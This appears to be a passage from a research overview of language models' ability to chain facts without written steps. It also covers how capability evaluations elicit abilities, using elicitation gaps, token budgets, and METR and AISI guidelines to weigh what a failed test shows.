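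On four-hop questions, every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance. Gemini would have answered about 19% correctly if each extra hop had reduced its correct answers by the same proportion. The drop looks more like a limit on how many facts a model can recall in one pass, although a limit seen in one set of models is weak evidence about their successors. The limit also depends on where the facts are. When the prompt included a lookup table for each hop and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It evidently had enough layers for four lookups in a row, at least when it only had to match text in the prompt.

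Models can more easily combine facts they can recall at the same time than facts that depend on one another. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps by 2026, and he set up two prediction market questions to test this. The easier question asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. A model can look up 92 and 76 in parallel and add them. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model must compute the sum, 82, before it can look up lead. Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler text and 20% without it.

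Greenblatt has also measured how well models solve easy math problems in a single pass. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* expresses the result as a time horizon, which is the time a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. To estimate it, a researcher records how long people take on each problem and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results:

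P(correct) = σ(*a* − *b* log *t*)

Here *t* is the human time, and the curve crosses 50% at *t* = exp(*a*/*b*). This puts weak and strong models on one scale. But human time is only a loose guide to the number of dependent steps, because a problem made up of many small calculations can take a person a long time even if a network can do them in parallel.

### Right answers that skip the hops

A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without working out the intermediate facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because the actor's name and that country often appear together, or because the United States is a common answer. The researchers therefore leave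 out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text.

Without such filtering, small models look surprisingly good. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested two open models on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. They counted how often each model failed the full question despite knowing every fact in it, which gives these compositionality gaps:

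| Hops | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters (%) | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 41 |
| 3 | 73 | 59 |
| 4 | 81 | 59 |

By this count, Llama 3 8B answered 41% of four-hop questions when it could recall each fact separately, while the much stronger models in Greenblatt's test were near chance on four hops. This is probably because models can answer many MQuAKE questions by association, not because the small model is better at chaining facts.

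Liu and colleagues also examined which names or places the two models' internal states encoded. They copied the state at a given layer and word into another prompt, then had the model continue that prompt. If the models worked through the hops in order, the linking facts should have become readable in earlier layers than the final answer. This happened on two-hop questions, but on longer ones the order often reversed. In Llama 3, the answer to a four-hop question became readable at layer 4 on average, at the last word of the question. The first linking fact became readable only between layers 5 and 6, at the word for the question's starting point.

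The researchers conclude that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. They disrupted parts of the network and found that this early recall could push a model toward an answer, much as intuition might. The effect was stronger in the weaker model and on longer questions. Readings from shallow layers are noisy, so they repeated the analysis with two kinds of filter. Despite this noise, the results make it risky to treat a correct immediate answer as evidence that the model carried out each step.

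Multiple-choice options can also let a model skip hops. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 967 four-hop questions. One is about a party founded in a certain year in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*. All four options are Irish parties, so a model can skip the two hops that lead from the play to Ireland. Answering directly, GPT-5.4 chose the right option 49.2% of the time (guessing would get 25%), but without options it wrote the exact answer only 22.9% of the time. With written steps, it chose the right option 70.8% of the time. Across the models tested, when a model knew all four facts, its direct answers were right only about 60% of the time, and steps added 22 percentage points. When a model got three of the four facts wrong, steps added nothing.

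Models can't use association in this way on the shuffled objects or web of lies tasks, because the names and swaps are arbitrary. So better scores on factual questions are only indirect evidence of how well models do these tasks.

### What the training text has to contain

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested chaining with arbitrary facts, which is closer to the BBH tasks. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. The test prompt gives the birth years of three people, then introduces three more and says whose birth year each of them shares. For example, the prompt might say that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and the model has to complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

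Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than guessing, scoring about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. When a short prompt stated a birth year directly, every model could repeat it at least 99% of the time, so the extra reasoning step must have caused the failure. Changing the wording or the kind of fact made no difference.

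These models had 24 to 32 layers, which should be ample for two lookups. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments with artificial training text, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly learned multi-hop retrieval when the text contained enough examples of it. Those transformers had an added component that mixes information from neighboring tokens. Training on ordinary web text apparently does little to teach models even a simple one-pass method, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of multi-hop retrieval early in pretraining. The 24- to 32-layer models were only pretrained, which may be one reason they did so much worse than the commercial models Greenblatt tested.

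Karmim and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, an employer and other details, plus one friend and one enemy. The training text gave these facts separately, but for one group of people it also included two-hop statements, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of that group and tested them on the rest of it and on the people without two-hop statements.

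When the text gave only separate facts, a model could recall 97% of them and still answer about 1% of two-hop questions correctly. Adding two-hop statements that left out the friend's name raised accuracy to between 54% and 76% on questions about people in the first group. Statements that named the friend did not help on their own. For people in the second group, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% whatever the text contained. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at that level for everyone.

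The researchers conclude that models need to see facts combined in training. But the models' successes may not involve much combining, because the training text already stated two-hop facts about the people in the first group. The researchers themselves suspect that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable method.

Larger models seem to have a reusable method for combining facts without written steps, within limits. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models fine-tuned on invented facts failed to combine two of those facts but could sometimes combine one with a fact learned in pretraining. The models could not have seen that combination before, because the invented fact was new. They can therefore chain facts in a single pass, but whether they do depends heavily on how they learned the facts.

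### Scores with steps allowed

With written steps, models have largely solved BBH. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (BBEH), written mostly by researchers at Google, reports that by early 2025 the best models scored above 90% and developers had stopped including BBH in reports on new models. BBEH replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that calls for similar skills. In the new version of shuffled objects, dancers trade partners many times, and the text labels some trades and later gives only the label when a trade is repeated. Word sorting uses an alphabet with two letters swapped, and multistep arithmetic uses newly defined operations.

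The team first tried to make the Boolean task harder by writing longer expressions, but this did not lower the model's score, because the model treated each expression as a line of Python code. They then replaced some of the *True* and *False* values with statements that the model has to judge true or false.

| Average over the BBEH tasks (%) | Best general-purpose model | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
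| Ordinary mean | 23.9 | 54.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 9.8 | 44.8 |

The harmonic mean of *n* scores is

*H* = *n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*ₙ)

and it gives low scores much more weight. A model that gets 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary mean of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. The general-purpose model's 9.8% therefore means that it did very badly on at least some tasks, while its typical score was higher.

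These scores are from early 2025, and models have improved much since. The scores were low partly by design, because the team had set a 70% ceiling for its two reference models. The drop from over 90% on BBH shows that models that can write steps may still fail when problems need more steps or steps in an unfamiliar form.

### Memorized questions, practice and extra layers

Improved scores on immediate answers have at least three possible causes besides a general gain in ability. The simplest is that the model saw the test questions in training. The BBH questions have been public since 2022, and OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. A memorized answer needs no working, so contamination would raise forced scores in particular and make written steps look less necessary than they are. It may have inflated Qwen4-Max's 90.2% on GSM8K,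 a test public since 2021. The large open models' forced scores of 63% to 66% on BBH suggest that they have not memorized most of its answers. Greenblatt's results are less likely to be contaminated, because the questions were new and Greenblatt kept them out of the published code.

Models may also have been trained on similar tasks. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on about 10,000 machine-generated questions like those in their test. The table shows the percentage of direct answers that were correct before and after this training.

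| | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama 3.3 70B, before | Llama 3.3 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among four options | 25.7 | 53.8 | 40.0 | 57.6 |
| Writing the exact answer | 9.3 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 19.4 |

Qwen3-8B went from guessing to answering more than half the questions correctly, above GPT-5.4's direct score. The researchers argue that training taught the models to carry information from one hop to the next, and the models did improve on six other benchmarks. But Qwen3-8B gained less than 3 points when it had no options to choose from, so much of its gain on the test itself may be skill at ruling out options. Unlike memorizing the test, this kind of practice can produce a real ability. Still, a newer model that succeeded this way would be succeeding because of its training text, not because it is larger or deeper.

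Extra layers explain less of the improvement than one might expect. PaLM 540B had 118 layers, yet Qwen 2.5 32B, with 64, solved more than twice the share of GSM8K problems without written steps in Kurtulush's tests. The three sizes of GPT-2 in Karmim and colleagues' experiment have 12, 24 and 36 layers, and all of them answered about 1% of two-hop questions about the people whose facts had appeared only separately. Depth could still matter for longer chains of facts. The developers of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude and Qwen4-Max have not published layer counts, so outsiders cannot check whether the models that chain more facts are also deeper.

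To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models that differ in one respect at a time. Some would have more but narrower layers, keeping the number of parameters the same. Researchers would also train half of the models at each depth on shuffling problems with immediate answers. They would then test all the models without written steps on published BBH questions and newly generated ones, with anywhere from three swaps to several dozen.

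| Main cause of better immediate answers | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Memorized questions | High scores on published questions, chance on new ones |
| Practice on similar tasks | High scores on new questions, but only in models that saw such problems in training |
| More layers | Deeper models handle more swaps than shallower ones trained on the same text |

None of the studies above does all of this. Karmim and colleagues controlled the training text, but their larger models were wider as well as deeper. The study by He and colleagues varied the number of layers in small networks, but trained them only on the task. Checking for memorization takes much less work because it needs no new models. A short program can generate any number of new shuffled objects and web of lies questions. Comparing a model's forced answers on these with its answers to the published questions would show how much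 of its score comes from having seen the test.

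## What a failed test shows about what a model can do

A model's benchmark score also depends on the prompt, token budget, tools and scoring rule. Changing any of these can change the score without changing the model's weights, as happened when Flan-PaLM wrote out steps on web of lies. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is really about a test configuration unless it states such conditions. Its audit of 18,574 papers evaluating language models found that most leave them out. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on, and an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

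A success sets a lower bound on ability, because the model can do at least that well under at least those conditions. The weight of a failure depends on how likely the test was to bring the ability out. Suppose a test would do so with probability *q* if the model had the ability, and that a model without it always fails. For someone who started with even odds, a failure gives

P(ability missing | test failed) = 1 / (2 − *q*)

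If there is a 50% chance that a model lacks an ability, failing a weak test that would detect the ability 20% of the time (*q* = 0.2) raises that chance to 56%. Failing a thorough test with *q* = 0.9 raises it to 91%. Repeating a test adds little if the attempts would fail for the same reason. For example, ten rewordings of an answer-only prompt all stop the model from writing out its steps, so they provide little more evidence than one.

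### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap measures how much a default test misses:

elicitation gap = score under the best known method − score under the default test

The default test counts as one of the known methods, so the gap is never negative. Taking answer-only prompting as the default and written steps as the only alternative, the Flan-PaLM scores that Wei, Hou and colleagues published give these gaps:

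| Task | Parameters | Answer-only (%) | CoT (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | 8 billion | 51.6 | 49.6 | 0 |
| Web of lies | 540 billion | 59.6 | 100.0 | 40.4 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 8 billion | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 540 billion | 0.4 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

The answer-only test understated what the largest model could do by 40 points on one task and 32 on the other. The true arithmetic gap was probably even larger, because a model makes fewer mistakes when it can run its calculations in Python. An evaluator who compared answer-only and chain-of-thought scores only on the small model would have concluded that the answer-only test missed nothing.

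The gap does not have to keep growing. Suppose scores under both methods follow the same S-shaped curve σ as models improve, but rise earlier under the better method. If *s* is the model's strength, the default score might be σ(*s* − 3) and the best score σ(*s*).

| Model strength *s* | −3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default score (%) | 0.2 | 4.7 | 18.2 | 50.0 | 95.3 |
| Best score (%) | 4.7 | 50.0 | 81.8 | 95.3 | 99.8 |
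| Gap (points) | 4.5 | 45.3 | 63.5 | 45.3 | 4.5 |

Weak models fail with either method and strong ones succeed with either, so the gap is widest in between. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports a pattern like this for rewordings. The gap between a model's score on the original questions and the share it gets right in at least one of several paraphrases tends to widen for mid-level models and narrow for stronger ones. (Luck inflates such gaps. Someone who guessed independently among four options on five paraphrases would get at least one right 76% of the time.)

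Other gaps shrink across the whole range of sizes tested. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares two tests of grammar, one that uses the probabilities a model assigns to text and one that asks the model in a prompt. For Google's Gemma 3 base models, in the languages with the most training text, accuracy was 47 points higher on the first test than on the second at 1 billion parameters, but only 7 points higher at 27 billion. Results from small models can therefore overstate or understate the gap in larger ones.

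### What evaluators try before they report a failure

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published guidelines for finding out what a model could do with a plausible amount of extra work. This matters partly because many users will try many approaches once a company releases a model. METR recommends that evaluators at least give the model basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, then let it reason in steps, use a command line and manage long tasks. By this standard, the answer-only BIG-bench scores could not show that a model lacked an ability.

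The evaluators first work on a set of practice tasks and sort the failures they see.

| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fixes it and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the practice tasks, but lets it stand in the final test |
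| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fixes it in the final test, or only on the practice tasks |

They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. They then state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team checks this by trying to improve it. METR also recommends running the procedure on a familiar model to see whether the score is reasonable, which gives some idea of *q*. METR described its advice as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

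METR counts a failure as spurious only if the fix works for nearly all tasks, and as real if the model needs advice specific to one task. Applying this rule to BIG-Bench Hard gives a less generous verdict than Suzgun and colleagues gave. "Let's think step by step" is general advice, so the failures it fixes are spurious. But the worked examples were specific to each task, and most of text-davinci-003's gain disappeared when the examples came from other tasks. Under METR's rule, failures that only task-specific examples could fix would be real.

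More recently, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which tells researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the material they use to develop prompts, and fix egregious failures. They should try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought, and check that the model uses its tools properly. They should also report methods that did not work, which saves colleagues from repeating them and makes it easier to assess a later claim that a model lacks an ability.

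Developers can usually do more than outsiders, and in its guidelines METR expected them to have much better agent software than its own basic version. Some developers also report their settings. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Anthropic's score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, averaged over 25 trials with reasoning at maximum. But in March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described the reporting of token, turn, time and spending limits as still inconsistent.

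### How larger token budgets changed a result

AISI tests models' hacking skills with short, self-contained tasks. It summarizes the results as a time horizon, the task length in hours of skilled human work at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, rather than 50%. Its earlier estimates allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

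The larger budget also made progress look faster. With the lower limit, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, which would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, because AISI had earlier said that the longest task in the set was 12 hours. Unless it has since added longer ones, the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted.

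A fixed token limit hurts performance most on long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack from AISI, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Individual runs of such tests are affordable. In the March 2026 study, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

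In other fields, more tokens sometimes made almost no difference. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three Anthropic and three OpenAI models on five benchmarks. The models could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and software summarized their earlier work when it grew too long. The table compares scores at the highest token budget in typical published tests with scores at a larger budget.

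| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
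| HealthBench (hard) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Tokens matter on the two software benchmarks, where AISI reports an improvement of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The gains over typical budgets were small because those budgets were already large. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends as much on the default test as on the best method. On HealthBench, scores hardly moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold, so something other than the token limit must hold the models back. It isn't necessarily a lack of ability, and McFadyen and colleagues stress that another way of using the tokens might have helped more.

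To judge whether a model has stopped improving, they calculate how fast its score *y* is still rising at the largest budget, *B*:

*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2

They call growth weak if *g* is below 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. AISI is developing a similar test, the "minimum informative budget", which checks whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. A score measured before the curve flattens is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

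This criterion is fragile when there are few tasks. The FrontierMath test had 12 problems and five runs per problem in each condition. One late success among those 60 runs adds 1.7 points to the score and makes *g* about 5.5, which is enough to change the result from a plateau to continued growth. Plateaus can also occur at very different levels. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leveled off after completing few of the steps, apparently because it could go no further, while the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview leveled off near the top.

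The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that using more tokens brings diminishing returns and eventually a plateau for models from every release period it covers. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took roughly 25 times as much compute during use. More tokens can substitute for training up to a point, but some failures remain.

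### Estimating the gap in advance

If evaluators could predict the gap, they would not have to find the best method for every new model. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made an early attempt with 77 open base models from 21 families. They condensed each model's scores on standard benchmarks into three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation between models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy on GSM8K:

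accuracy ≈ σ(*β* · *S* + *α*)

Here *S* stands for a model's three numbers. The researchers fitted the weights *β* and the constant *α* separately for answer-only and CoT prompts, so the distance between the two curves predicts the gap.

The curves were fitted to 47 weaker models, each trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, and checked on 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate for both kinds of prompt, and more reliable than predictions from model size or training compute. CoT prompting gained more from stronger models than did self-consistency, which samples several chains and takes the most common answer. The fitted weights suggest that general knowledge and programming skill mattered much more with CoT prompts, whereas better common sense did not necessarily increase the benefit of CoT.

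This works only if the weaker models already show part of the effect, and the two smaller Flan-PaLM models showed none of it on multistep arithmetic. The hinted tests from van Adrichem and colleagues partly address this problem by getting a signal from models that score near zero. Neither approach can predict the gain from a prompting method that no one has invented yet.

Performance may be easier to extrapolate across token budgets. In AISI's March 2026 study, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on cyber tasks by about the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every doubling adds the same amount, that is 5.4 points per doubling, and runs with 2 and 8 million tokens would be enough to predict the result at 50 million. The gains have to shrink eventually, however, and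 runs with fewer tokens may not show at what budget that happens. AISI still lists prediction from such runs as an open question.

METR's guidelines suggest adding a safety margin for improvements that evaluators have not found, and checking later whether it was large enough. The margin may have to be large, because AISI's protocol cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

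### How much help is too much

If every failure might be a failure of elicitation, no test could ever show that a model lacks an ability. Enough help, such as putting the answer in the prompt or training the model on thousands of solved examples, can turn almost any failure into a success. "The model can't do this" is therefore testable only if it specifies a limit on help. Researchers have proposed limits on cost, on the information the helper supplies and on training.

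*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines ability by the probability that a model succeeds within a given compute budget. Below a threshold close to zero, success is practically impossible, and above a higher threshold the model solves the task reliably. Tasks in between are ones that it solves only now and then. The security company Irregular, AISI's partner in the March 2026 study, expresses a similar idea in money:

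cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

If each attempt costs $10, a success costs an average of $20 when the model solves the task half the time, $1,000 when it solves it 1% of the time, and $1 million when it solves it once in 100,000 attempts. In the study, cost per success fell as the budget for each attempt grew, then rose as failing runs used up more tokens. Evaluators can use the budget with the lowest cost per success as a practical stopping point.

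What counts as too expensive depends on who is paying, so AISI matches its effort to the skills, knowledge and computing resources of the people it is concerned about. The limit will also change as tokens get cheaper. A success rate of 1% is useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer.

Help can also give away part of the solution. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 25.2 points from the first submission to the best with this feedback, and 9.3 points without it. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, where a model could try each option. On a yes-or-no task such as web of lies, telling the model it was wrong would reveal the answer. The 2022 prompts didn't give away answers but could supply a method, which METR's rule on task-specific advice would exclude.

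*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompts or steering (changing a model's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. It also requires good average performance over a range of similar prompts, so one lucky wording would not be enough.

A model can lack an ability by a criterion that limits training but have it by one that limits information. Wei, Hou and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM with arbitrary symbols as labels, for 4,000 steps on 22 language datasets. Its average on 20 BIG-bench tasks about transforming lists of numbers rose from 19.2% to 37.4%, while more of its ordinary instruction tuning raised it only to 23.1%. The model had lacked the ability by the training criterion, since its weights had to change. But the training contained nothing about transforming lists, so the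 model can't have learned the answers or task-specific methods from it. It more likely got better at using the examples in its prompt.

The same training lowered this model's average chain-of-thought score on BIG-Bench Hard from 30.5% to 17.7%. Fine-tuning that brings out one ability can therefore suppress another, so a low score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability either.

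The amount and content of training therefore matter more than whether any took place. Training a model for a few thousand steps on unrelated tasks is closer to eliciting an ability it already has, while training it on thousands of solved web of lies questions would be closer to teaching it the task. No one has established a general cutoff between the two, so a claim that a model lacks an ability should state how much help the evaluators allowed. The evidence supports the claim that the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM could not do web of lies in a single attempt with three worked examples and no further training. It does not support the same claim about other models of that size, because two models from 2024 with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored above 90% when they wrote out steps.
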